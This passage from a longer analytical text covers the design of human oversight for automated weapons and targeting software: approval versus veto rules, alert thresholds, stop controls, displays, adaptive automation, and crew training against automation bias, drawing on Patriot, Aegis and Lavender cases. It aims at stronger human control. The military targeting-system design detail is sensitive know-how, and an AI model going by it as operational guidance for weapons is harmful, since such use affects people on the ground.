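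## Designing the alerts, displays and stop controls

CNN's sources said that senior officials bypassed on-screen warnings about old intelligence before the strike on Minab. Bloomberg's sources described staff who took the absence of a warning as reassurance. Better design can make both mistakes less likely. Designers have to decide what the machine may do without human approval before they design alerts or buttons, because an alert that gives the supervisor ten seconds to respond is useless if the weapon fires after five.

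### What the machine may do without asking

Sheridan's ten-level scale measures automation as a single quantity. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides it into four functions, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. The table applies this to the earlier example of a strike on a warehouse.

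| Function | What it covers | A reasonable setting | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Collecting images, signals and database entries | High: the software collects without asking | Nobody notices that a feed stopped an hour ago |
| Analysing it | Matching the building to a category and scoring the match | High, with the evidence one click away | Reviewers quote the score but can't say what it rests on |
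| Selecting a decision | Proposing a strike, a weapon and a time | Low: several options, including waiting | Reviewers almost always take the first option |
| Carrying out the action | Releasing and guiding the weapon | A person approves the release; the flight is automatic, with a way to divert | The weapon does something its supervisor did not expect |

Parasuraman and his co-authors judge an automation setting first by how it affects people's workload and situation awareness, how complacent it makes them and which skills they lose. They then consider how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong decision or action would do. By these tests, software can reasonably collect images by itself because a useless image does little harm, but a strike needs more human involvement because nobody can undo it.

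The functions are less separate in practice than in the scheme. Israeli officers had to approve each strike on a person marked by Lavender, so the action involved little automation. But the software had already done the analysis, and according to +972's source, the officer checked little except the target's sex. If designers automate much of the analysis, they have to give the person approving the action an independent way to check it, or the approval will add little.

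Some human-factors researchers also doubt that levels of automation predict how operators behave in complex systems. Experiments with simulated drones support their doubts. In one, people supervising up to four drones did best when the software proposed actions and waited for consent, but a follow-up by some of the same researchers found no such advantage. In a third experiment, a similar arrangement produced the worst results.

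### Acting on approval or acting unless vetoed

When a machine receives no response from its supervisor, the supervisor may agree with it, may be busy with something else, or may have pressed a button while the communications link was down. A machine that needs approval will wait in all three cases, but one that acts unless vetoed will go ahead, and the log will look the same each time. For example, if the supervisor is unavailable for 5 percent of 1,000 actions, a veto system will carry out those 50 actions with nobody watching, while an approval system will hold them.

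A veto makes sense when waiting would usually do more harm than a wrong action, as with a missile about to hit a ship. Approval is better for irreversible actions that can wait a few minutes. A unit might use both, with a veto for missiles and approval for aircraft, but this depends on the machine telling them apart. In 2003, a Patriot system's computer labelled a British Tornado jet as a missile, so this rule would have let the system fire on the jet unless an operator vetoed it.

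Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, compared giving operators a veto with less automated arrangements. Twelve people each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. In three versions of the software, participants armed and fired the weapons themselves, with different amounts of planning help. In the fourth, the drones armed and fired automatically, but a box appeared up to 30 seconds beforehand so that the participant could veto the action. Each participant did a quiet session with 7 unexpected events and a busy one with 13. Occasionally, a chat message removed a target from the list, and a participant who missed the message might destroy the target anyway.

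Participants destroyed seven wrong targets in the busy sessions and one in the quiet ones. Each person had about three chances to make this mistake in the busy session and two in the quiet one, so the error rates were roughly 19 and 4 percent. People with the veto made more of these errors than people with two of the other versions, which Cummings and Mitchell saw as a sign of automation bias. But so did people with the most basic version, a text table and manual firing, who had no automatic firing to rely on. Only three people used each version, and the differences were not statistically significant. The experiment is better evidence that busy supervisors miss cancellations than that a veto causes the problem.

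*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), the full report on the experiment, shows that the veto version performed best on several measures and that the drones spent less time waiting for attention. Participants also tended to understand the current situation better, probably because they had fewer buttons to press. A commander who tracked only speed, targets destroyed and awareness would choose the veto without seeing how often it let a wrong action through.

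Cummings and Mitchell conclude that a veto may be unsuitable for releasing weapons but acceptable for lower-risk work such as reconnaissance. Their data can't establish this, but the argument doesn't depend on more mistakes getting through when weapons are involved, because a strike on the wrong building matters much more than a wasted photograph.

### Slowing the stream

If the system doesn't limit their workload, overloaded supervisors limit it themselves. During a busy session in the drone experiment, one participant focused on two drones at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to control all four, missed six targets and left one drone circling for almost five minutes before noticing. The first did better, but neither the commander nor the software had chosen which drones to neglect.

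A cap on cases per hour limits the average load. A hold stops new cases when the queue grows, so it also protects the supervisor when many arrive at once. The single reviewer in the staffing calculations has 24 cases an hour, two-minute reviews and a five-minute window. Without a hold, a system that acts unless vetoed would act before the reviewer has finished in 61 percent of cases. A hold could limit the reviewer to two cases, one under review and one waiting, with the system setting aside any others without acting on them. In the same queueing model, 17 percent of the cases that reach the reviewer would then be late, but about six cases an hour, a quarter of the total, would never reach the reviewer.

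If 1 percent of cases are wrong and the reviewer catches every error seen in time, the hold prevents one wrong action about every nine hours and sets aside about 55 cases to do so. If 10 percent are wrong, it sets aside five or six cases for each wrong action prevented. For buildings that will still be there tomorrow, the hold only delays action, and most commanders should be willing to accept that. If the targets are mobile launchers, some of the 55 will have moved and may fire later. If they are incoming missiles, nobody will have tried to stop those 55, so a defensive system needs more reviewers or tighter limits set in advance.

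A hold has to stop the weapon as well as the display, or the weapon will continue to act while the screen shows no activity. Someone also needs the authority to lift the hold in an emergency, and the system should record who did so and why. If the crew lifts the hold every day, or labels most cases "urgent" to get around it, either the crew is too small or the limit is wrong.

### Safe defaults and stop controls

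The system needs a default action for when a supervisor does not answer. The inspection drones that Xu and colleagues tested kept working while their pilot dealt with another drone, and held position or flew home if they met a critical problem. This is safe for a drone that photographs buildings. A drone carrying explosives may have too little fuel to wait and no safe place to land, and an air-defence system has no harmless default, because holding fire may let a missile through. Planners have to choose the default for each weapon and place. The default must also be stored on the weapon itself, because a broken link may be why the supervisor has not answered.

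*Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes the interface as a way to step in when other controls fail or events on the ground make the plan obsolete. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Neither document specifies how to design a stop control, but the earlier cases suggest several requirements.

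The supervisor should be able to stop one weapon, every attack that relies on the same doubtful source, or everything. If the only button stops everything, a supervisor with doubts about one target must either ignore them or leave the base undefended. A cover over the button that stops everything can prevent accidental presses, but stopping a single attack should take one movement.

The display should also show how long the supervisor has left to give the order. In the warehouse example, the crew can divert the weapon until 14:30, but they need 50 seconds to receive the order and turn the weapon. The supervisor's countdown should therefore end at 14:29:10. If it ran to 14:30, the supervisor might keep checking for another 50 seconds and send the order too late.

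After pressing the stop button, the supervisor needs to know whether the system has sent the order, whether the weapon has received it, and whether the weapon has turned away. A light that comes on when the button is pressed confirms only that the order was sent. The stop order should also have its own route to the weapon where possible. In the OFFSET trial, the commander most needed to recall the drones when they were falling, but could not because the control display was not receiving their positions.

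Supervisors also mistake which mode the system is in. According to Scharre, the officer who ordered Patriot launchers to "ready" in 2003 did not realise that the system would then fire by itself. The label on the control should state the consequence, for example "Ready: system may fire without further orders". Xu and colleagues reduced the risk of this confusion by marking a drone under manual control on every view at once, so that the pilot did not have to remember which screen was up to date. If supervisors regularly press a button twice, or phone the crew to ask whether an order has worked, the display is not giving them enough feedback.

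### How many alerts should be real

Alerts can direct a supervisor to the recommendations most likely to be wrong, but when errors are rare, even a good alarm can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose 1 percent of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and an alarm flags 90 percent of the wrong ones and 5 percent of the sound ones. It flags 9 of the 10 errors and about 50 of the 990 sound recommendations, so only about 15 percent of its alerts are correct.

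This alarm is still very useful. Checking its roughly 59 alerts for two minutes each takes about two hours, while checking every recommendation would take 33. Only one error remains among the recommendations it did not flag, an error rate of about 0.1 percent, compared with 1 percent across all recommendations.

The supervisor sees five or six false alerts for every real one. In experiments by James Bliss and colleagues in the 1990s, most people responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. A supervisor who did the same, and couldn't tell real alerts from false ones, would open 15 percent of the alerts and find one or two of the nine errors, and might never learn about the others.

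As the targeting software improves, a smaller share of the same alarm's alerts are real. The share is two-thirds when 10 percent of the software's recommendations are wrong, but about 2 percent when 0.1 percent are wrong. Whoever updates the targeting software therefore has to recheck the alarm's threshold.

The table shows three possible thresholds for an alarm, again with 1,000 recommendations and 10 errors.

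| Threshold | Errors caught | False alarm rate | Real alerts | False alerts | Share real | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60% | 0.5% | 6 | 5 | 55% | 22 minutes |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | 9 | 50 | 15% | 2 hours |
| Loose | 99% | 20% | 10 | 198 | 5% | 7 hours |

Moving from the strict threshold to the middle one catches three more errors and adds about an hour and a half of checking, or half an hour per error. Moving from the middle threshold to the loose one adds about five hours and catches, on average, slightly less than one more error. The designer should lower the threshold as long as the harm prevented is worth the extra time. Five hours of staff time is well spent if it prevents the bombing of a school, provided the staff are available and the strike can wait. It would be poorly spent if the error would only lead a drone to photograph the wrong hill, so the threshold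 should differ between types of target.

The calculation assumes that the supervisor checks every alert properly, which is less likely with 208 alerts than with 11. Using two grades of alert is one way to keep the weak warnings without so many interruptions. The system can sound an alarm and hold the action for the 11 cases most likely to be wrong, and show the rest as quiet marks on the map for anyone who has time to look.

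The alarm, like a human reviewer, needs evidence that the targeting software doesn't have. Supervisors who dismiss real and false alerts equally fast, or turn off the sound, are no longer using the alarm to find errors, however many it caught in laboratory tests.

### Showing doubt, dates and disagreement

Planners can use the list of what the supervisor must know to decide what the screen shows, but how it shows each item also affects what people do. In the drone experiment, one version of the software highlighted future periods when several drones would need attention at once. Forecasts for the next five minutes were very likely to come true, while those for 10 to 15 minutes ahead were much less certain. The display did not show this difference, and in busy sessions participants treated all the forecasts as equally likely. They added to their own work by asking headquarters to postpone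 attacks that might never have caused a problem. In those sessions, participants performed worse with this version than with the other three, although it gave the most advice.

Paler shading for less certain forecasts might have helped. For targets, a test result for similar cases is more useful than a bare score such as 0.87. "In tests, 30 of 100 buildings with hidden roofs were not what the software said" gives the reviewer a reason to look again. The age of an image should appear on the image itself, because a reviewer in a hurry will not open a separate window to find it.

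Averages can hide disagreement between sources. Suppose radio intercepts suggest a 90 percent chance that a lorry is a missile launcher, while this morning's drone image suggests 10 percent. One of the sources is probably badly wrong, but a reviewer who sees only a combined score of 50 percent may read it as moderate doubt about the lorry. Showing both figures, with their dates, lets the reviewer see what to investigate.

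A supervisor can't read all the raw data either, so most displays need summaries. *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) proposes a display for fighter pilots who direct several drones. The researchers worked with military pilots to sort information about a mission plan into five levels. The top level shows the expected success of the whole mission. The second shows how well the plan meets its objectives and how risky it is, and the third covers matters such as timing, resources and danger to friendly aircraft. These three levels are always visible, and the pilot can open the bottom two for details such as the state of an engine. Icons are light grey when all is well, yellow for a moderate problem and red for a serious one.

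This display is a compromise between showing everything, which clutters the screen, and showing only faults, which leaves the pilot without a picture of normal operation. In simulations, airline and drone pilots using earlier displays of this type accurately identified abnormal states, but the researchers have not yet evaluated this one with fighter pilots. One example in the design shows 60 percent for objectives, 80 percent for risk and 40 percent for overall success, and a pilot could not tell from the screen how the first two figures produce the third. An overall figure helps a pilot compare two plans, but it may look more exact than it is.

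A light grey icon could mean that the software has checked and found no problem, or that it has no data. At Minab, some staff reportedly confused the two. A display should mark "not checked" differently from "checked, nothing found", even if this makes the screen less tidy.

Details should open beside the overview and not replace it. An early version of Xu and colleagues' interface automatically turned the view toward any drone the pilot selected, zoomed in and followed it. Pilots reached the details faster but complained that they lost track of the wider mission, so the designers changed to a gentler zoom. A supervisor who zooms in on one building may likewise miss an ambulance on the next street.

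### When explanations help and when they mislead

A system's transparency is how much it shows about what it is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen. Showing the reasons sometimes helps a supervisor catch mistakes. In 2016, Joseph Mercado and colleagues asked 30 people to direct unmanned vehicles with the help of software that recommended one of two plans and was sometimes wrong. Participants chose correctly more often when the software showed its reasoning and uncertainty, and they neither took longer nor reported a higher workload.

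Explanations can also make people more likely to accept wrong advice. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave people an AI adviser that was about as accurate as they were at judging the tone of reviews and answering law-school admission questions. The advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

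Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) ran experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a statistical model. People who could see how the model calculated its estimate were worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake than people who could not, apparently because they had more information to take in.

None of these participants was watching a weapon, so the experiments do not give an error rate for a targeting cell. But they show that designers cannot safely assume that adding an explanation will help. Puscas similarly warns that dashboards meant to explain the AI in a weapon can add complexity that compromises human control.

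Whether an explanation helps may depend on whether it gives people something they can check. "Lorries, guards and a warm roof are consistent with an ammunition store" sounds reasonable, but a bakery with a night shift could produce the same evidence. "The only sign of military use is a database entry from four years ago" shows the reviewer where the case is weak. Explanations should therefore include the evidence against a recommendation and list any evidence that is missing. A test of the display should count how often people accept wrong recommendations with and without the explanation, because people may like an explanation that makes their decisions worse.

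### Deliberate friction

An extra step can make a reviewer think before agreeing with the machine, although designers usually try to remove steps. The most direct method is to ask reviewers to record their own judgment before they see the machine's. They can then compare the two, and a disagreement gives them a reason to look again.

In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested such steps with 199 people who chose ingredients for meals with advice from a simulated AI. Some participants had to answer first, some had to wait for the advice, and some had to ask for it. These participants relied on wrong advice less than people who saw the advice with an explanation. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a purchasing team that asks only whether users like a product might reject the better design.

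The time it takes to record a first judgment can cancel out the benefit. Suppose it adds half a minute to a two-minute review. With 15 cases an hour, the average time to clear a case, including the wait, rises from 4 minutes to 6 minutes 40 seconds, and the share that misses a five-minute window rises from 29 to 47 percent. If the machine acts unless vetoed, many more actions would go ahead before a reviewer had finished checking them. The delay matters less in an office where analysts take 20 minutes per target and the strike waits for them. Two extra minutes per target would only require about 20 reviewers on duty instead of 18.

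Under time pressure, friction works better when it applies to only some cases. If reviewers record a first judgment in one case out of five, the share of cases that miss the window rises only to about 32 percent. Those could be cases where the software is known to be weak, such as buildings with hidden roofs, plus a few random ones to keep reviewers in practice.

Extra steps don't always make reviewers think. If an "Are you sure?" box appears after every approval, they soon click through it automatically. Requiring a written reason works better if the reason has to mention something specific to the case, such as what the reviewer saw in the latest image. When the reasons become identical, or first judgments take one second, the step is adding delay without any benefit. Extra steps also belong on the action that is harder to undo, which for most strikes is approval, so approving should take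 more effort than stopping.

### Automation that adapts to the supervisor

Alerts, caps and friction could in theory change with the supervisor's condition, an approach called adaptive automation. The software would monitor signs such as gaze, pupil size or heart rate, estimate whether the supervisor was overloaded, and then take over a task or give one back.

The simplest version responds to where people look. In the convoy experiment by Jei and colleagues, the display highlighted only the critical changes that the commander had missed. Students who had these cues in their second trial did clearly better with them, but those who had them in their first trial scored about the same in both. This pattern would appear if practice and the cues each helped by a similar amount, so it does not rule out a real benefit. But the cues did not make the first decision after an interruption significantly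 faster. They also appeared only on the main display, so someone looking at another screen could miss them.

It is harder for software to take over whole tasks. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested this approach for the US Army with 24 of its aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours. In a simple simulator, the aviators had to keep a moving circle on a target, watch for warning lights, answer radio calls and manage fuel at the same time. Measuring workload from bodily signals in real time is still unreliable, so the researchers used a computer model that estimated workload from the tasks in progress. The software offered to take over a task when the estimate was too high and to give one back when it was too low.

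In half of the 10-minute sessions, an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds for switching. The study also varied who controlled the switching. In half of the sessions, the aviators decided whether to accept a switch (a voluntary handoff), and in the other half the software switched by itself (a forced handoff). The simulation froze several times, and the aviators answered questions about what was happening.

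| Average result | Panel, voluntary | Panel, forced | No panel, voluntary | No panel, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiving the current state (0 to 1) | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Understanding it (0 to 1) | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Foreseeing what comes next (0 to 1) | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Radio task (0 to 100) | 77 | 41 | 62 | 48 |
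| Self-rated workload (0 to 100) | 60 | 62 | 62 | 61 |

Aviators understood the situation better with voluntary handoffs, which is the clearest result. They also did much better on the radio task. Some of the gain in understanding may come from the questions, because one example asked which tasks the software had recently taken over, and that is easier to answer for someone who has just pressed the switch. Perception, however, was somewhat better with forced handoffs.

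Vogl and colleagues' averages do not support their conclusion that the extra panel increased workload and harmed awareness, or their recommendation to leave it off by default in demanding flight. With the panel, aviators were better at foreseeing what came next and at multitasking, and they rated their workload about the same. Only their understanding was lower. The researchers reversed the performance scores so that higher values would mean more workload, but then seem to have read the multitasking result backwards. Until someone resolves this, the study is not a good reason to hide what the automation is doing.

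The researchers also found that aviators spent less time looking at automated tasks after voluntary handoffs, and interpreted this as better-calibrated trust. On the fuel task, the share of viewing time fell from 18–33 percent to 12–14 percent. But the software was designed to score only about 80 percent, so watching it may have been sensible. A weapons supervisor who agrees to a handoff and then looks away could be showing automation bias.

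Asking for consent also has a drawback, because the request arrives when the supervisor is already overloaded. Vogl and colleagues would reserve forced handoffs for emergencies such as an imminent collision. They would display a clear reason for the handoff and give the supervisor a quick way to take control back.

Operators can face extra mental effort just after control switches between them and the automation. *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences* (2023), Charles Rowan's dissertation at the US Naval Postgraduate School, reports three experiments with 40 people each, using a similar set of simulator tasks. In the third, the tracking task switched between manual and automatic control after 5, 10 and 15 minutes. Participants' pupils, which tend to widen with mental effort, were larger in the 30 seconds after a switch than in the 30 seconds before. When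 Rowan compared full minutes before and after, the difference was no longer significant.

Performance did not measurably change around the switches of control, so people seem to have coped by working harder. However, the software recorded performance as five-second averages, which could hide a brief lapse. Pupil size is also an uncertain guide to workload in this experiment, because participants' left pupils were slightly larger under low workload than under high. Each session included both light and heavy workloads, so at least one switch coincided with a change in the amount of work. The half-minute is therefore only a rough allowance for planning.

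In the earlier missile example, the supervisor had 45 seconds to intervene, so adjusting to a task handed back at the start could take up 30 of them. If the software switched a task every minute, the supervisor would spend half the time adjusting. Designers can reduce this by setting the workload that triggers a takeover well above the workload that triggers a return, and by blocking returns while a decision is pending.

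Designers should also be careful about which task the software takes over when a supervisor is overloaded. It would be safer for the software to take over drone routing or routine messages, or to hold new cases, than to stop waiting for approval and act unless vetoed. Changing the approval rule is the most tempting response, but it would let the software treat silence as permission when the supervisor is least likely to notice the change or answer in time.

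## Choosing, training and organising the crew

Alerts and stop controls still depend on a person recognising that something is wrong. People who identify aircraft by hand can usually tell when the work is going badly, because they are doing it themselves. Someone supervising a machine that does this work has to know where it tends to fail, notice when it is failing, and take over a task they may not have done for hours.

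Each of these abilities can become a training aim that an instructor can check. Before seeing the software's score, a reviewer should be able to say whether a nomination is of a type the software handles badly, such as a building with a hidden roof. The reviewer should catch a fault during an ordinary busy shift without being told to expect one. After two quiet hours, the reviewer should be able to take over the task and finish it within the intervention window.

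### Drills and expertise in the Patriot force

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, gives the most detailed account of such training and of how hard it is to introduce. He began working on Patriot in the late 1970s and drafted a paper in 1992 on the dangers of trusting its automatic mode. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls that a warrant officer who had investigated the 2003 shootdowns told him the paper "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in Iraq.

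The Army's board of inquiry criticised Patriot training for teaching "rote drills" instead of judgment. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) explain in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* that drills suit jobs with a fixed sequence of steps, such as setting up a launcher. An air battle has no fixed sequence, so a trainee could pass every task on the checklist and still be "clueless" about the battle as a whole. Crews who are good at the routine may also believe they are ready for combat, a condition the psychologists Gary Klein and Linda Pierce called "experiosclerosis".

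Hawley and his co-authors wanted crews who could recognise that a situation was unusual and work out what to do. They argued that crews develop this ability through deliberate practice, in which an expert watches the trainee closely and explains why each decision was good or bad. Much of the unit training they observed was closer to free play, with crews running a simulation without a coach. Crews also need new scenarios, because a group recognises a scenario and starts to game it after about three uses. A crew that trains once a week therefore needs about 18 new ones a year.

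The researchers cite an estimate that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, or roughly two years of full-time work, to become an entry-level expert in a complex activity. An American officer could qualify to control a Patriot battery's fire in about eight months, while an Israeli officer needed at least 31 months for the equivalent job, including time served in a unit. An American enlisted assistant could qualify in about nine months, and more than half of the assistant's initial course covered maintenance. American air traffic controllers needed 28 to 40 months.

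The figure of 5,000 hours is only a rough guide, because it does not come from air defence. A 2014 review by Brooke Macnamara and colleagues found that deliberate practice explained 26 percent of the differences in performance at games, but less than 1 percent in professions. Eight months still looks short when two organisations with similar jobs take more than three times as long, though Hawley and his co-authors do not claim that the Israelis or the air traffic controllers have found the right length.

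### How far the Army followed

Hawley's team spent five years trying to put its recommendations into practice. *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a trial of deliberate practice with soldiers from an operational Patriot unit, with extra training equipment and with experienced soldiers as instructors. The trial went well, and the Army let units buy the equipment but did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered the most important part.

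By 2017, according to Hawley, the Army had accepted that Patriot is not always right. It had increased oversight of decisions to fire, put incidents like those of 2003 into training, and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But it had not made training much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. Practising the 2003 incidents helps crews recognise them if they recur, but the next failure may look different.

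Interviews with 29 Patriot soldiers suggest that awareness of automation bias had improved more than understanding of the system. For *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (2019), Drzymala, Graves and colleagues asked the soldiers to rank eight problems by how much they could harm a mission. They ranked incomplete understanding of how the system works first and automation bias near the bottom. Most soldiers said their training had stressed the danger of automation bias so heavily that they would not simply accept what the system recommended.

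That confidence may be misplaced. The warrant officers, who specialise in the system, worried more about automation bias than the others did, although the groups were too small for a reliable comparison. An operator who doesn't know how a maintenance fault distorts the radar picture can follow every procedure and still accept a wrong identification. The soldiers said they had taught themselves much of what they knew about the system, often while deployed. Drzymala and colleagues therefore recommend teaching why the system behaves as it does, as well as which settings to change.

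### What the Navy does differently

The Navy's Aegis system, which the *Vincennes* carried, has much the same functions as Patriot and can also fire by itself while a person watches. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares how the Army uses Patriot with how the Navy uses Aegis. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. The Navy's training and doctrine favour human decisions, and Aegis crews can automate identity checks, classification and firing separately.

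Aegis and Patriot also differ in staffing. On an Aegis ship, several qualified officers and sailors help to identify each aircraft, and they can do this by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A Patriot battery's control station has a crew of three, one of whom handles communications. If one of the other two is busy or absent, the remaining one has to do both jobs.

The comparison shows that two organisations can use similar machines very differently, but not that the Navy's way causes fewer mistakes. Kahn and colleagues give no error rates, and the *Vincennes* crew misread a system that was working correctly. Kahn and colleagues' evidence on Navy training includes a manual from 1991, three years after that shootdown, so the manual can't show how the crew had trained. It warns that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft may be faulty, but tells crews to assume that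 a contact is an enemy if time is short and no correct reply arrives. Sailors who distrust the equipment could still shoot down a friendly aircraft under that rule.

The Navy's response to the *Vincennes* is a better model for training. After more than ten years of research, the Navy concluded that Aegis crews needed to practise adapting their decisions to ambiguous situations, and that ships had to train whole teams as well as individuals. For example, testing only whether the coordinator can read an altitude will not show that nobody else checks the reading.

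### Choosing people

Experienced people can still supervise poorly. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which presents a questionnaire on how prone people are to complacency, cites research that found complacency in both experts and novices. Such a questionnaire could help identify people who need extra training. It is less suitable for selecting operators, because candidates can guess which answers the examiner wants.

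A work-sample test is harder to fake. American air traffic controllers take aptitude tests before training and then have to show their skill at each stage. A unit could give candidates an hour of nominations that includes some mistakes, and count both the mistakes they catch and the sound nominations they reject. Motivation also matters because much of the learning is self-directed. Hawley and his co-authors point to the Army's warrant officer pilots, who can spend a whole career flying instead of moving on to staff jobs.

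### Training with failures

Experiencing a failure can teach people something that a warning does not. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated plant with an automatic system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants experienced the system missing faults, while others were only told that it might fail. The first group later monitored the alarms more carefully and made fewer errors of omission. But they were no better at checking the system's diagnoses, and they made as many errors of commission as the others.

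The lesson was therefore specific to the kind of failure trainees had seen. A reviewer who has seen the software overlook a clinic may start looking for clinics but still believe it when it mistakes a bakery for an ammunition store. Instructors need to plant both kinds of failure, omissions and misidentifications, in training.

Trainers also have to choose how often failures occur in exercises. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each case and is busy 80 percent of the time reviews 192 cases in an eight-hour shift. If 1 percent are wrong, that is about two errors a shift, and the reviewer would need 26 shifts to practise on 50 errors. The imbalance can be far greater in air defence. In Iraq in 2003, there were thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile. No crew can learn to recognise missiles at that rate, but a crew that trains only on scenarios full of missiles will expect every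 odd track to be one.

Trainers can use sessions with frequent failures to teach operators to recognise them, then long sessions with rare failures to teach operators to keep looking. They can also combine the two. In 2007, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that brief bursts of baggage screening with many targets and full feedback reduced misses in the stretches that followed, when targets were rare and there was no feedback. A review cell could easily spend fifteen minutes on this before a shift.

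Feedback should cover good recommendations that the supervisor rejected as well as errors they missed, or it will push people towards rejecting everything. It should also cover what was on the screen at the time. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) found that some people followed a wrong automated diagnosis after looking at the information that contradicted it. Telling them to check the sources would not help, because they had already done so. An instructor has to go back through the case with them and ask what each source implied.

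### Teaching the system's error patterns

In a 2000 study by Linda Skitka and colleagues, classroom instruction about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. Bahner and colleagues found the reverse when people experienced the automation's misses during training. The two methods may therefore complement each other, although nobody has shown this in a targeting cell.

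Explaining why a machine fails can also lead operators to trust it too much. In 2003, Mary Dzindolet and colleagues asked people to look for camouflaged soldiers in photographs with help from an automatic detector. Participants who learned why the detector might make mistakes trusted and relied on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted. Having a plausible reason for a few errors may have made the rest of its output seem safe.

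Training is more useful if it teaches supervisors when to act differently. For example, they could be told that the software is wrong about 30 percent of buildings with hidden roofs, so they should get another image in those cases. They can't act on a general warning that the software can make mistakes. Trainees should practise sorting cases by such error rates until they can do it quickly.

These measures do not make a crew immune to over-relying on the machine. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 research review, concludes that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias and that simple practice does not overcome complacency. The experiments above are compatible with this, since they found that certain kinds of error became less frequent but did not disappear. They also involved small groups and measured behaviour soon after training, so they do not establish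 how large the benefit would be in a command post, or how much of it would remain after six months of working with a machine that is nearly always right.

### Practising without the system

In a 1998 review of training studies, Winfred Arthur and colleagues found that after more than a year without practice, the average person performed worse than about 92 percent of people would have just after training. Performance declined more on mental tasks than on physical ones.

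Pilots show a similar pattern. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still fly by hand and scan the instruments fairly well, even if they had practised little. Many had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, planning the next step, and recognising a failed instrument. An exercise without the system should therefore make a targeting crew work out the situation from the original reports and decide what it means, not just enter coordinates by hand, which is the skill least likely to have faded.

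Crews also need to practise with a system that is running but giving wrong answers. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* describes a simulated plant where people got used to a reliable aid, which then either disappeared or gave a wrong answer. Their accuracy fell much more when the aid was wrong than when it disappeared. Chen and colleagues summarise another experiment, in which about half of the participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and those with the most automation did worse when they had to return to manual work. If an instructor starts an exercise by announcing that the system is down, the crew does not practise the harder task of discovering that it has failed.

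### Watches and rotation

Patriot operators typically work 12 to 24 hours at a stretch when deployed, according to Drzymala and colleagues, but rarely do long periods of monitoring at home. They therefore tend to experience their first long, boring watch on deployment, when the missiles are real. At least some exercises should run for a full shift in which almost nothing happens, with a fault near the end.

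The length of these watches is itself a problem. In 1997, Drew Dawson and Kathryn Reid found that after 17 hours awake, people did as badly on a tracking task as they did with a blood alcohol level of 0.05 percent. Mackworth's test suggested that even rested people need half an hour off after each half hour of watching, so a screen that someone must always watch needs two people on duty. If alarms are reliable and the supervisor has an hour to respond, one person who checks back regularly may be enough.

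Each change of watch creates another risk, because the new supervisor does not yet know the situation. The outgoing supervisor should stay for a while and explain what is in progress, what looks odd, which data feeds are missing, and what mode the system is in.

### Splitting the work and adding a second reviewer

Watching for faults and approving actions compete for attention, so it makes sense to give them to different people. In the experiment with simulated engine gauges, people detected automation failures very well when that was their only job. But the person watching must be able to stop an action directly. In Uruzgan, the analysts who saw a child could reach the ground commander only through the drone crew, and the warning got lost.

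A second reviewer can catch errors that the first misses, but may make review worse if each relaxes because the other is there. If each reviewer independently catches half of the wrong recommendations, together they catch 75 percent. If relaxing lowers their individual catch rates to 25 percent, together they catch only 44 percent, less than one careful reviewer would catch alone. Two reviewers who use the same outdated database will also miss the same errors.

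In a 2000 study, Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to follow the automation's wrong instructions and to miss events it failed to report.

For a second review to be of any benefit, the second reviewer should judge the case without seeing the first reviewer's answer, preferably from different evidence. A third person then settles disagreements. The cell that needed 18 reviewers on duty for 1,000 cases a day would need 35 if two people reviewed every case, but only 21 if the second review were limited to the fifth of cases where the software is weakest or where a mistake would be worst.

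### Permission to stop

A supervisor who expects punishment for stopping an action will hesitate. The Army's inquiry into the 2003 shootdowns recommended reprimanding the tactical director who did not stop the engagement of the American fighter. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what they had learned from their training and commanders. If the director had stopped the launch and the target had been a real missile, the criticism could have been just as severe.

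Some organisations reward caution openly. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, who study organisations that rarely have serious accidents, describe a sailor on the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson* who reported losing a tool on the flight deck. The crew diverted airborne planes to bases on land until they found the tool, and the sailor was commended at a ceremony the next day.

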